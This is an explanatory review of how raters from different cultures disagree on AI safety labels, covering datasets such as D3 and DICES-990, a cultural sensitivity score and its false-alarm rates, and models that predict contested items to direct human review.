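# Predicting Which Safety Labels Will Divide Raters Across Cultures, and Using the Predictions to Direct Human Review

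## Why predict where raters from different cultures will disagree?

A safety label records a person's judgment of whether a piece of content, called an item, is safe. An item may be a social media comment, a conversation with a chatbot, or an image that a model has generated from a written prompt. The person who labels it is called a rater, or in many papers an "annotator". Companies and researchers collect tens of thousands of these labels, and raters from different countries often label the same item differently. Paying people from many cultures to rate every item would reveal those differences, but few projects can afford it. Some researchers therefore propose training a model to predict which items will divide raters, and concentrating human review on those items.

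### What a majority vote hides

In one conversation from DICES-990, a dataset of chatbot exchanges, a person says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters judged whether this last reply seemed unsafe for any reason, including harmful content, bias and misinformation. They could answer yes, no or unsure, according to the wording in *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people's answers. Most people would see the reply as harmless, though some may find it a little cold.

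Developers use such labels to fine-tune chatbots, build filters and score finished models. A mistaken "safe" label can therefore teach the chatbot to produce harmful content, cause the filter to let it through and lead the evaluation to count it as a success.

Most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per item (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*), and they commonly then keep the majority's answer. Suppose seven raters from group A and three from group B all rate the same two items.

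| | Group A (7 raters) | Group B (3 raters) | All ten | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 says unsafe | 3 say unsafe | 4 say unsafe | Safe |
| Item 2 | 3 say unsafe | 1 says unsafe | 4 say unsafe | Safe |

The two items have the same totals and the same final label. But everyone in group B finds item 1 unsafe and almost nobody in group A does (between-group disagreement). Item 2 splits each group internally (within-group disagreement), so knowing a rater's group hardly helps predict their answer. Item 1 is a contested item, one on which groups of raters give different safety judgments. Its label also depends on who was in the pool. With seven raters from B and three from A, the same opinions would have led to an unsafe label. If only three of these ten raters, chosen at random, were assigned to an item, there would be a 29% chance that nobody from group B saw it.

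### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree for reasons other than culture, including carelessness. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) included five plainly inoffensive control comments among the 40 that each participant rated, and removed anyone who failed even one. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 13 raters from DICES-990 after looking for signs such as suspiciously fast work or the same label on every conversation. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but not an attentive person who misreads one comment.

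Other splits come from an unclear item or an unclear rule. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected hate speech labels from five English-speaking countries and found that the countries' majority labels differed on 692 of 1,580 posts. Two members of the team looked for the likely reason in 400 of those posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity, with sarcasm as the most frequent single cause. These attributions are judgments, and the two readers agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. Ambiguity is also hard to separate from culture. For example, raters in four countries labelled a joke about Harlem, the New York neighbourhood, as hateful and those in South Africa did not, possibly because the joke makes little sense to someone who doesn't know the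 place.

Individual raters also differ greatly. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), a companion paper to *D3CODE*, found that individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, against 2.9% for country and 0.7% for world region. Part of this individual variation was associated with moral values. Participants who put more weight than their compatriots on protecting others from harm gave higher offensiveness scores, but a country's average on the same moral scale had no significant effect.

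Differences between groups remain after all this. Davani and colleagues compared eight world regions and found significant differences in 25 of the 28 pairs. Lee and colleagues tested whether countries differ more than random groups of raters do. For each post, they drew two random groups of five from the 25 ratings, took each group's majority label, and measured how often the two labels matched. They repeated this 100,000 times. Random groups matched on about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Singapore and South Africa matched on 74.0%, more than eight standard deviations lower, while Australia and the United Kingdom matched on 83.7%.

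Some of that gap may be noise. Raters in Singapore and South Africa also agreed least among themselves, so the majority vote of five of them is an unreliable basis for comparison. The team also recruited its Singaporean raters through a platform it used for no other country. Noise is less likely to explain why, in eight of the ten country pairs, raters from one country called posts hateful significantly more often than raters from the other.

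### Guidelines that ask for an opinion and guidelines that impose a rule

How much raters disagree also depends on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite each rater's own judgment, which a researcher needs in order to learn how people see hate speech. Prescriptive guidelines tell raters to apply one written standard whatever their own views, which is what a platform needs when it enforces its content policy.

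Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and 0.78 in the group asked to apply detailed criteria. The third group was asked to apply only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa of 0.15 was no better than that of the group asked for opinions.

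This third result helps explain a finding in D3, the dataset that *D3CODE* introduced. Half of its participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own notion. The definition was only one sentence long, so it left most of the judgment to the rater. Regional differences were smaller among those who saw it, but they remained significant.

Under a prescriptive rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule needs rewriting, whereas under descriptive guidelines it may be the information the project set out to collect. However, it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a rater sincerely holds a different belief or made a mistake. Detailed rules also require a choice about whose cultural standard to follow, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can shut out minority views just as majority voting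 does.

### Four datasets and a map of values

Four datasets supply much of the evidence on cultural disagreement. The table gives their sizes after Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) removed unusable raters for *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. The original counts can be higher. DICES-990, for example, began with 173 raters and 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

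| Dataset | Items | Raters | Average raters per item | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 4,554 social media comments | 4,309 | 30 | 21 countries of residence |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | United States, India |
| CREHate | 1,580 online posts | 1,039 | 26 | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States |
| DIVE | 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image | 636 | 32 | Residents of the United Kingdom and United States, born in 50 countries |

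CREHate is a dataset by Lee and colleagues. DIVE comes from *Whose View of Safety?* by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), who balanced their raters by age, gender and ethnicity but did not recruit by country of birth.

None of the four datasets is a random sample of what people post or what models produce. Davani and colleagues picked half of the D3 comments because earlier raters had tended to split over them. Rastogi and colleagues started from more than 6,000 image pairs and prioritized those on which earlier safety judgments were most evenly divided. The DICES conversations come from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, and the CREHate team searched for posts with words that local people associate with hatred. Contested items may therefore be much more common in these datasets than in ordinary traffic. D3's participants also had to report a high level of English, so its raters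 from Egypt or Brazil come from only part of each country's population.

To compare raters from dozens of countries, Saakyan and colleagues borrow a map from political science. The World Values Survey interviews people around the world about what matters to them, and Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two scales capture more than 70% of the differences between countries in the answers. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal autonomy. Cutting both scales at zero produces four cultural quadrants:

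| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Secular** | Quadrant II | Quadrant I |
| **Traditional** | Quadrant III | Quadrant IV |

The map also has smaller divisions called cultural zones, such as Latin America, Catholic Europe and the Confucian countries. The zones follow values and history more than geography, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone. Saakyan and colleagues assign each rater to a zone or quadrant by country, preferring the country where the rater was born or has lived longest to the one where they live now.

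It is a crude measure because it gives everyone from one country the same position. A quadrant can also group Confucian and Orthodox European countries together, since they fall on the same side of both lines. DICES-990 has only two countries, so comparing quadrants there just means comparing Americans with Indians.

### How much culture explains

People in different zones also differ in age, gender and ethnicity, any of which might explain why they rate differently. Saakyan and colleagues dealt with this by fitting multilevel regressions to eight datasets, the four above and four others. The basic model for graded ratings is

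$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the harm rating that rater $i$ gives item $j$, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is the rater's tendency to be harsh or lenient across all items, $v_j$ is the item's general severity, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. For yes-or-no ratings they used the logistic equivalent. They then added the raters' demographics, and then their cultural zones, and tested whether the zones improved the fit by more than chance would.

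The zones did so in six of the eight datasets. One exception, NLPositionality, drew 97% of its raters from a single zone, so it could hardly have shown an effect. In the other, DIVE, zone helped when it was the only information about the rater but added nothing once the model included demographics. DIVE recruited its raters by ethnicity, and all of them lived in Britain or America, so ethnicity probably already provided most of the information that country of birth could add.

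Yet adding zones reduced the variance of $u_i$, the spread in how harsh raters are, by only 4.64% on average. If the standard deviation of harshness is 1 before accounting for zones, it is about 0.98 afterwards. The average is this high largely because of CulturalFrames, a dataset of generated images, where the reduction was 18.51%. The mean for the other seven datasets is about 2.7%. The CulturalFrames result may partly reflect differences between images rather than raters, because raters from each culture judged a separate set of images.

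A difference between zones can be statistically significant and still explain little of the variation in how harshly people rate. A significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero, and with 153,000 ratings, as in D3, even a small average shift between zones is easy to detect. The variance figure measures how much that shift matters compared with everything else that makes people harsh or lenient, most of which varies within zones. One Brazilian rater therefore represents Brazil poorly, and measuring a group's judgment requires several ratings from that group.

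The 4.64% figure doesn't measure how many items divide cultures, because the regression gives each zone a single adjustment for all items and has no term for a zone's reaction to a particular item. Suppose raters in one zone object to insults against religion but not to sexual jokes, and raters in another do the reverse. If both zones mark the same number of items unsafe, their adjustments are equal and culture appears to explain nothing, even though the zones disagree on every one of those items. The regression gives a project reason to look for cultural disagreement, but the project has to look item by item to decide where to send its raters.

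In a smaller study, *DiaSafety-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) had three raters from Nigeria and three from India relabel 1,095 short chatbot dialogues from an existing English dataset whose labels the paper treats as Western. Under the original labels, 501 dialogues were unsafe, compared with 959 under the new ones. All six new raters agreed with the original label on only 32.6% of the dialogues.

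These numbers overstate the cultural gap. A 3-3 tie among the six new raters counted as unsafe, and for two categories that make up half the dialogues, the original labels came mostly from automatic classifiers. Six volunteers are also very few, and the three Nigerians agreed with one another only slightly (a kappa of 0.19, against 0.42 for the Indians). The gap is still large in the category of biased opinions, which was not one of those two. The original labels marked 98 of its 221 dialogues as unsafe, and the new raters marked 218. Their written reasons suggest this is because they often took the chatbot's failure to challenge a prejudiced remark as agreement.

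### The proposed procedure

Projects don't ask raters from every group about every item because it costs too much. Rastogi and colleagues paid each DIVE rater $22.50 for judging about 50 images, which comes to more than $14,000 for 1,000 images. At the same rate, 100,000 images would cost over $1.4 million. If every group would give the same answer for most of those images, most of that money would be spent on collecting repeated answers.

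Saakyan and colleagues recommend that projects on a tight budget use a trained model to decide which items raters from many cultures should see first. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Label a sample across cultures.** Raters from several groups judge the same items, with enough people in each group that one careless or unusual rater cannot settle the group's answer.
2. **Define "contested".** A rule turns the ratings into a mark for each item. Saakyan and colleagues look for culturally sensitive items, meaning those that probably only one cultural quadrant would judge unsafe, and other rules would pick out other items.
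3. **Train a predictor.** A language model learns from the sample to tell contested items from the rest by their content alone.
4. **Score the remaining items.** The model gives each item that has no cross-cultural ratings a score for how likely it is to divide raters.
5. **Send the chosen items to people.** A model in this role is a triage model, since its score decides what people review first. The review budget, the number of human judgments that the project can pay for, determines how far down the ranking they get. Raters from the different groups then supply the labels, and the model's score never stands in for one.

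## How is a contested item defined and measured?

Saakyan and colleagues identify contested items with a cultural sensitivity score, which estimates the probability that exactly one cultural quadrant would judge an item unsafe. This rule determines how common contested items appear to be, and any mistakes in it enter the triage model's training.

### The cultural sensitivity score

The calculation starts with one item's ratings, grouped by the raters' quadrants. Item $i$ has $n_{iq}$ ratings from quadrant $q$, of which $k_{iq}$ are "unsafe". Where raters used a graded scale, Saakyan and colleagues usually count anything above the lowest point as unsafe, because they want to miss as few harmful items as possible. In D3, raters scored the offensiveness of comments on a five-point scale. Davani and colleagues, who collected those scores, count only the top three points as offensive, so a score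 of 2 is unsafe in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis but inoffensive in theirs.

A validity filter then counts a quadrant for an item only if at least three of its members rated the item and those raters were not all of one gender, one age group or one ethnicity. This prevents a few similar people from representing a whole culture. The filter is lenient, since two men and a woman satisfy the gender condition. Saakyan and colleagues also had to drop the ethnicity condition for several datasets, including D3, which did not record ethnicity, and DICES-990, where everyone in Quadrant III belonged to a single ethnic category.

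Three votes are weak evidence about a quadrant, so the next step turns the count into a probability. Let $\theta_{iq}$ be the share of all potential raters in the quadrant who would call the item unsafe. Before any votes come in, the method treats every value of $\theta_{iq}$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is what statisticians call a Beta(1,1) prior. The votes then shift the distribution up or down, and $H_{iq}$ is the resulting probability that most of the quadrant would find the item unsafe:

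$$\theta_{iq} \sim \text{Beta}(1 + k_{iq},\; 1 + n_{iq} - k_{iq}), \qquad H_{iq} = P(\theta_{iq} > 0.5)$$

There is a simple way to find $H$. It equals the probability of getting at most $k$ heads in $n+1$ tosses of a fair coin. With three raters it takes these values:

| Unsafe votes out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The last step combines the quadrants. The score for quadrant $q$ is the probability that its majority finds the item unsafe while the majority of every other valid quadrant finds it safe:

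$$S_{iq} = H_{iq} \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{iq'})$$

Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if $S$ exceeds 0.5 for one quadrant. At most one quadrant can exceed 0.5, because the scores are probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. An item with only one valid quadrant gets a score of zero, because there is no other valid quadrant to compare it with.

An item doesn't always count as sensitive when the majorities in two quadrants disagree. If two of three raters in one quadrant label it unsafe and one of three in another does, $S$ is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.47, which is just too low. The score also depends on the number of valid quadrants. Suppose all three raters in one quadrant label an item unsafe and one of three does in every other quadrant. With one other quadrant, the score is 0.64 and the item counts as sensitive, but with two, the score is 0.44 and it doesn't. Adding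 a third quadrant can therefore stop an item from counting as sensitive even when its raters agree with those in the second.

### Two worked examples

One D3 comment angrily wonders how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of eight raters in Quadrant I (secular, self-expression) found it harmful, whereas all five in Quadrant IV (traditional, self-expression) did. For Quadrant IV, $H$ is 63/64, or 0.984. For Quadrant I it is 1/512, or 0.002. The score is therefore

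$$S = 0.984 \times (1 - 0.002) \approx 0.98$$

Only 5 of these 13 raters objected, so a majority vote would label the comment safe even though both quadrants took part. The average D3 comment has about 30 ratings, so the published example probably omits some. Any additional valid quadrant would multiply the score by a number below 1, which makes 0.98 an upper limit.

The other example is a CREHate post that wishes Uganda well in its fight against homosexuality, which it links to violence and grooming. In Quadrant I, 11 of 15 raters found it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in Quadrant II (secular, survival). The two values of $H$ are 0.962 and 0.109, so

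$$S = 0.962 \times (1 - 0.109) \approx 0.86$$

Here a majority vote gets the same answer as Quadrant I, because 12 of the 20 raters say the post is harmful. The project would miss it only by leaving Quadrant I out altogether. (The count may be incomplete here too. Lee and colleagues collected about 25 ratings per post, so five votes could be missing. The total would fall below half only if all five said safe.)

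Both posts count equally as culturally sensitive, but only the D3 comment needs more than a diverse pool of raters. A project that recruits from every quadrant and then takes a majority vote would still mislabel it.

### How many items the score flags

Saakyan and colleagues applied the rule to the six datasets in which several quadrants had rated the same items. In one of these, Severity, people in eight countries rated 66 kinds of harmful content.

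| Dataset | Items with two or more valid quadrants | $S$ above 0.5 | $S$ above 0.7 | $S$ above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| D3 | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Mean of the six | | 10.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

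The mean gives the nine items of NLPositionality as much weight as the thousands in D3, but pooling all the items gives a similar figure, 11.5%. The threshold has a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes about two thirds of the sensitive items, so most of them have scores between 0.5 and 0.7. In D3, the average score of a sensitive comment is about 0.66, estimated from how many comments pass each threshold. So even if all the assumptions behind the score were correct, about a third of these comments would be wrongly classed as ones that a single quadrant finds unsafe.

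The paper's abstract gives the prevalence as roughly 10% of items, which matches the table. Its conclusion warns that about 10% of *unsafe* items could go unnoticed, which is a different quantity. The paper doesn't report how many D3 comments at least one quadrant found unsafe, but its counts of quadrant judgments imply that between 11% and 18% of those comments are sensitive.

The 10.9% figure for D3 combines the sensitive comments that could be lost by omitting each of the four quadrants, so no single gap in recruitment would lose all 485. Quadrant III (traditional, survival) accounts for 289 of them, Quadrant I for 126, Quadrant IV for 58 and Quadrant II for 12. A project without raters from Quadrant III could lose 6.5% of the dataset, while one without raters from Quadrant II could lose 0.3%.

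Quadrant III's share may be large because its raters object to particular kinds of content that others accept, or because they give higher scores to everything. The majority in Quadrant III found 60% of D3 comments unsafe, compared with 48% in Quadrant I and 37% in Quadrant II, though the quadrants did not all rate the same comments. Any score above the minimum counts as unsafe, so a habit of avoiding the lowest score would be enough to produce many such comments. Quadrant II's share is small partly because it had enough raters on only 28% of the comments, compared with 56% for Quadrant IV and about 97% for Quadrants I and III.

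### Disagreements that the definition leaves out

If all four quadrants have valid ratings, their majorities can disagree in 14 ways. An item counts as culturally sensitive only in the four cases where exactly one quadrant's majority rates it unsafe. The definition excludes the six two-against-two splits and the four cases where exactly one quadrant's majority rates the item safe.

Saakyan and colleagues chose the narrow version to measure one kind of mistake, in which a project labels an item safe because it didn't ask the people who would have objected. A two-against-two split is less likely to go unnoticed, since half the quadrants object. But it is at least as contested in the ordinary sense, and a project studying where cultures differ would want to find it. Items that only one quadrant finds safe matter to anyone worried about excessive caution, because a filter trained on the majority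 label would block content that one culture considers harmless. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that developers may always side with whichever group calls an item unsafe and end up with models that refuse too much.

This problem does not arise with only two valid quadrants, because whenever they disagree, exactly one of them finds the item unsafe. In DICES-990, the definition therefore covers every disagreement between the American and Indian majorities, subject to the threshold. The label is broader there than in the part of D3 that all four quadrants rated, so the prevalence figures are hard to compare.

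### How many flags come from chance

Small groups of raters from two quadrants can disagree by chance, even if the same share of people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. Any item that the score flags in that case is a false alarm. Saakyan and colleagues don't report how often this would happen, but it can be calculated from their formula.

With three raters in each quadrant, the score passes 0.5 when the numbers of unsafe votes in the two quadrants being compared are 3 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 0. If half of all people would call the item unsafe, this happens in 14 of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes, or 22% of the time. If only 10% of people would, it happens about 4% of the time. The next table includes other rates and a larger panel.

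| Share of people in both quadrants who would say unsafe | False alarms with 3 raters per quadrant | False alarms with 15 raters per quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 17% | 8% |
| 40% | 21% | 22% |
| 50% | 22% | 30% |

The filter requires at least three raters, and D3 has about 30 per comment. Three raters is the worst case for items that most people find harmless, because a larger panel almost eliminates false alarms on them, but it isn't the worst case for items that divide everyone evenly. The score depends on which side of 50% each quadrant falls, and if the true share is exactly 50%, extra raters can't settle the question. One panel will lean slightly towards unsafe and the other slightly towards safe, and with a large panel even a slight lean can produce a score that looks conclusive.

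Using more quadrants makes false alarms less likely, because one group must fall on the unsafe side by chance while all the others fall on the safe side. With three quadrants of ten raters each and a shared rate of 50%, the false alarm rate is 9%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 also reduces false alarms, from the 30% in the table to 8%.

False alarms could therefore be common in D3, because many of its comments had split earlier raters and a typical comment has only two or three valid quadrants. How common they are depends on how many comments divide every quadrant about evenly, which nobody has reported. Saakyan and colleagues caution on the study's project page that the estimates rest on "low sample sizes per item per quadrant".

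A direct check would be to shuffle the raters' quadrant labels at random, leave every rating in place, and count how many items the rule flags as sensitive. Repeating this many times would show how many sensitive items to expect if quadrants made no difference. If shuffled labels produced around 400 sensitive comments in D3, most of the 485 would be noise, whereas a count of 50 would mean most were real. Saakyan and colleagues describe no such test, and nobody else appears to have published one for this score.

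The closest substitute is *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), a dataset of 300 memes that raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China each saw in their own language. Like Lee and colleagues, Bui and colleagues compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of five raters. Majority labels matched on 79% of memes for two random groups, 74% on average for two countries, and 67% for the United States and India. The figure for the United States and India is about six standard deviations below the figure for random groups, so chance can't explain the difference.

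However, much of the disagreement on any particular meme probably comes from chance and individual differences. Two random groups disagreed on 21% of memes, compared with 26% for an average pair of countries. The random groups mixed people from all five countries, so some of that 21% may be cultural. Even so, a difference between two countries' labels on a single meme is weak evidence of a cultural divide.

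Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries rated certain memes differently. About 85% of their reasons concerned matters such as social norms, history and attitudes to minorities, while 10% concerned ambiguity and 5% language errors. This is only limited evidence that the differences were cultural, because people asked why two countries disagreed can usually think of a cultural reason, even if the split was due to chance.

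### Measures that ignore groups

The simplest alternative is to measure how divided the raters are as a whole. If a share $p$ of them label an item unsafe, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$. Entropy is another common measure of how mixed the votes are. Both are zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes split evenly. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes models that learn to predict a single disagreement score of this kind, or the full spread of answers an item would receive.

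These measures don't require information about the raters, so they work on any dataset with individual votes. But they can't distinguish a cultural divide from general disagreement among raters. In the earlier example of groups A and B, both items had four unsafe votes out of ten, and so the same variance of 0.24, even though only item 1 divides the groups.

If the groups are known, one can split the variance into between-group and within-group parts. For item 1, which one of seven raters in group A and all three in group B called unsafe, 64% of the variance lies between the groups. For item 2, the share is less than 1%. Chance differences between small groups inflate this share.

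Total variance can also miss the items that matter most. If 3 raters out of 30 object and all three come from the same small group, the variance is only 0.09, and the item looks almost settled. Some of the variation also has nothing to do with the item. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model trained to predict total disagreement would learn partly from these inconsistencies, which are hard to predict from the text.

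### GRASP and the whole dataset

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, measure something different: whether the members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Their group association index is a ratio:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between members and non-members}}$$

A value of 1 means that the group's members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. Above 1, they agree with one another more, so the group has a shared view that sets it apart. Below 1, they agree with outsiders more, which suggests that the group contains subgroups with different views. In the main analysis, the numerator and denominator are both chance-corrected agreement scores, on the same scale as kappa.

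Prabhakaran and colleagues check whether a result could be due to chance by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles, keeping every rating in place, and recalculating the agreement scores. The cultural sensitivity score has no such test. On D3, six of the eight world regions had an index significantly above 1, but only three remained significant after a correction for running many tests. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest value at 1.36, followed by North America at 1.31. The index was close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere, the study's name for the Chinese-influenced region.

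D3 contains regional differences that shuffling removes, but the agreement scores being compared are low. North Americans scored 0.143 among themselves and 0.110 with everyone else, so even people from the same region agreed only weakly.

The index describes a group's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it can help a project decide which groups to recruit but not which items they should review. A newer measure, from Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), has the same limit. They compare how polarized opinion is within a real group and within random groups of the same size, and they average the result over all comments because the estimates for single comments are too noisy. If five raters are divided between two groups, for example, the smaller group has at most two raters. In their tests, reliability improved quickly up to about 20 raters per item and slowly after that,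 although only two of their four datasets had that many.

If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the votes on both comments makes each group look divided internally and hides the split between women and men. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore measure each comment separately before averaging. A triage model needs a label for every training item, so it has to rely on the noisy item-level estimates that pooling and averaging avoid.

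### NUTMEG and careless raters

The cultural sensitivity score gives every vote equal weight, so a rater who clicks at random counts as much as a careful one. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) designed *NUTMEG* to remove such noise while keeping the disagreements between groups. Older methods of this kind assume that each item has one correct label and treat other labels as errors, so they may mistake a minority's sincere view for poor work. NUTMEG instead assumes one correct label per group.

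In the model, each item has a true label for each group, and each rater has their own probability of paying attention. An attentive rater gives their group's label, while an inattentive one picks an answer according to their own habits. The model uses the votes to estimate how reliable each rater is and each group's true label for each item. A rater who often disagrees with their own group gets less weight on every item.

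Ivey and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where the right answers are known. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five votes. As the groups disagreed more often, the older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard older model.

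The labels of small groups were still difficult to determine. In a simulation where the groups disagreed on 20% of items, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, even 15 votes per item were too few. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a project should make sure each group has enough raters, rather than simply collect more votes overall.

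NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between groups when it was rare, because a single stray vote could look like a group's dissent. This is the same error as the false alarms above, and it could affect many labels if only about a tenth of items are contested. The model also assumes that attentive members of a group never disagree. In safety ratings, individual differences are much larger than national ones, so the model could misclassify a sincere dissenter as careless.

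The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues cleaned the labels in a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education, and trained classifiers on the cleaned labels. For politeness, these classifiers predicted each group's answers better than those trained on raw votes or majority labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to safety, there was no significant difference. The researchers read the examples and found that most were highly subjective. Raters differed, for example, over whether a swear word spoils an encouraging remark.

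### Country as a stand-in for culture

Sorting raters into quadrants by country is open to the objection that a country isn't a culture. India and the United States each contain many religions, languages and regional traditions, and a person may have moved between countries or belong to a minority in one. A map with only two scales also leaves out most of what distinguishes one society from another. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

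Saakyan and colleagues accept most of this. They describe the division into quadrants as reductionist, and note that the map may encourage fixed ideas about cultures and stigmatize developing countries. They defend grouping raters by country as a "necessary pragmatic starting point" because safety datasets don't record which culture raters identify with, and country is the best information available. They recommend it only where a project has no survey of its raters' values and hasn't asked about their cultural identity.

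They also offer some evidence that the measure is meaningful. Adding quadrants to their regression improved its predictions of ratings in six of eight datasets, before they took demographics into account. How a rater's country is defined also matters. In DIVE, cultural zones based on country of birth helped predict ratings, while zones based on nationality did not. In PRISM, where people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots, country of birth predicted ratings slightly better than country of residence.

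Bui and colleagues used a stricter standard for the people who rated their memes. For each country, they recruited native speakers who had spent most of their lives there, held its nationality and identified only with its culture. This gives a clearer contrast between countries but excludes migrants and anyone with a mixed background.

D3 recorded only where its raters live now, so some may have been assigned to the wrong quadrant. That would make the quadrants look more alike than they are, and the score would miss real cultural disagreements in addition to flagging accidental ones.

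## How well does a model trained on contested items find new ones?

The simplest triage model reads an item and outputs one score for how likely it is to divide raters. This approach, called direct prediction, does not predict how a particular person or group would answer. When Saakyan and colleagues tried it on culturally sensitive comments, their models' F1 scores were only slightly better than that of a rule that flags every comment. However, F1 is a poor guide to how useful a triage model would be.

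### Learning the disagreement itself

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, developed the idea for doctors who grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The doctors often disagree, and a model that predicted where could pick out patients who need a second opinion. For each photograph, the team calculated the probability that two grades drawn at random would differ:

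$$U = 1 - \sum_{l} p_l^2$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. A direct model learns to predict $U$ from the photograph. An alternative is to train a classifier to predict the shares $p_l$, then calculate $U$ from its predictions.

Raghu and colleagues proved that the two-step method overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor who sees the histories calls one patient healthy and the other ill, so neither case is disputed. The classifier is given only the photograph, so it predicts an even split for both patients, which gives a $U$ of 0.5. A direct model learns that such photographs have zero disagreement.

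In their tests, the direct model gave a disputed case a higher score than an undisputed one 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best two-step model. (Guessing would achieve 50%.)

The advantage seems to disappear for text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) compared the two methods on offensive, hateful and toxic comments and found that they performed about equally well. One likely reason is that raters of a comment usually see the same text as the model, whereas a doctor with a patient's file has information the model lacks.

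### Three training targets

A project can turn its ratings into a training target in at least three ways. Each has its own loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

| Form | Target for each item | Usual loss | Score for ranking items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A disagreement rate $d$ | $(\hat d - d)^2$ | The predicted rate $\hat d$ |
| Soft label | The share $p_k$ of raters who gave each answer $k$ | $-\sum_k p_k \log \hat p_k$ | The entropy of the predicted shares, $-\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$ |
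| Yes-or-no classifier | $y = 1$ if the item is contested, 0 if not | $-y\log\hat y - (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$ | The predicted probability $\hat y$ |

If three of five raters call a comment unsafe, its disagreement rate could be 0.4, the share who disagree with the majority. Its soft label would be 0.6 unsafe and 0.4 safe, which has an entropy of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the disagreement rate nor the entropy depends on the raters' groups. The classifier's target can take groups into account, because it depends on how the project defines a contested item.

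Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, to predict the share of raters outside the majority. They used five datasets on subjective questions such as offensiveness, politeness and everyday ethics. The model did best on offensiveness, where its average squared error was 0.086, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.29. That is almost as large as the difference between a unanimous vote and a two-to-one split, which is 0.33 because each of these posts had three raters.

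Wan and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no target, which was 1 if any rater dissented. On two of the five datasets, the model predicted "no disagreement" for every item. In one of these, a collection of social norms, the reported error implies that about 90% of items had some disagreement, so the training probably failed.

Adding the raters' demographics gave mixed results. Listing all three raters' profiles next to an offensive post made no difference, but pairing the post with one rater's profile at a time raised F1 from 66% to 86%. The second format repeats every post once per rater, which Wan and colleagues note works like oversampling. If copies of the same post appeared in both the training and test data, test answers could also have leaked into training. A triage model couldn't use the raters' profiles anyway, because it has to score items before anyone has chosen the raters.

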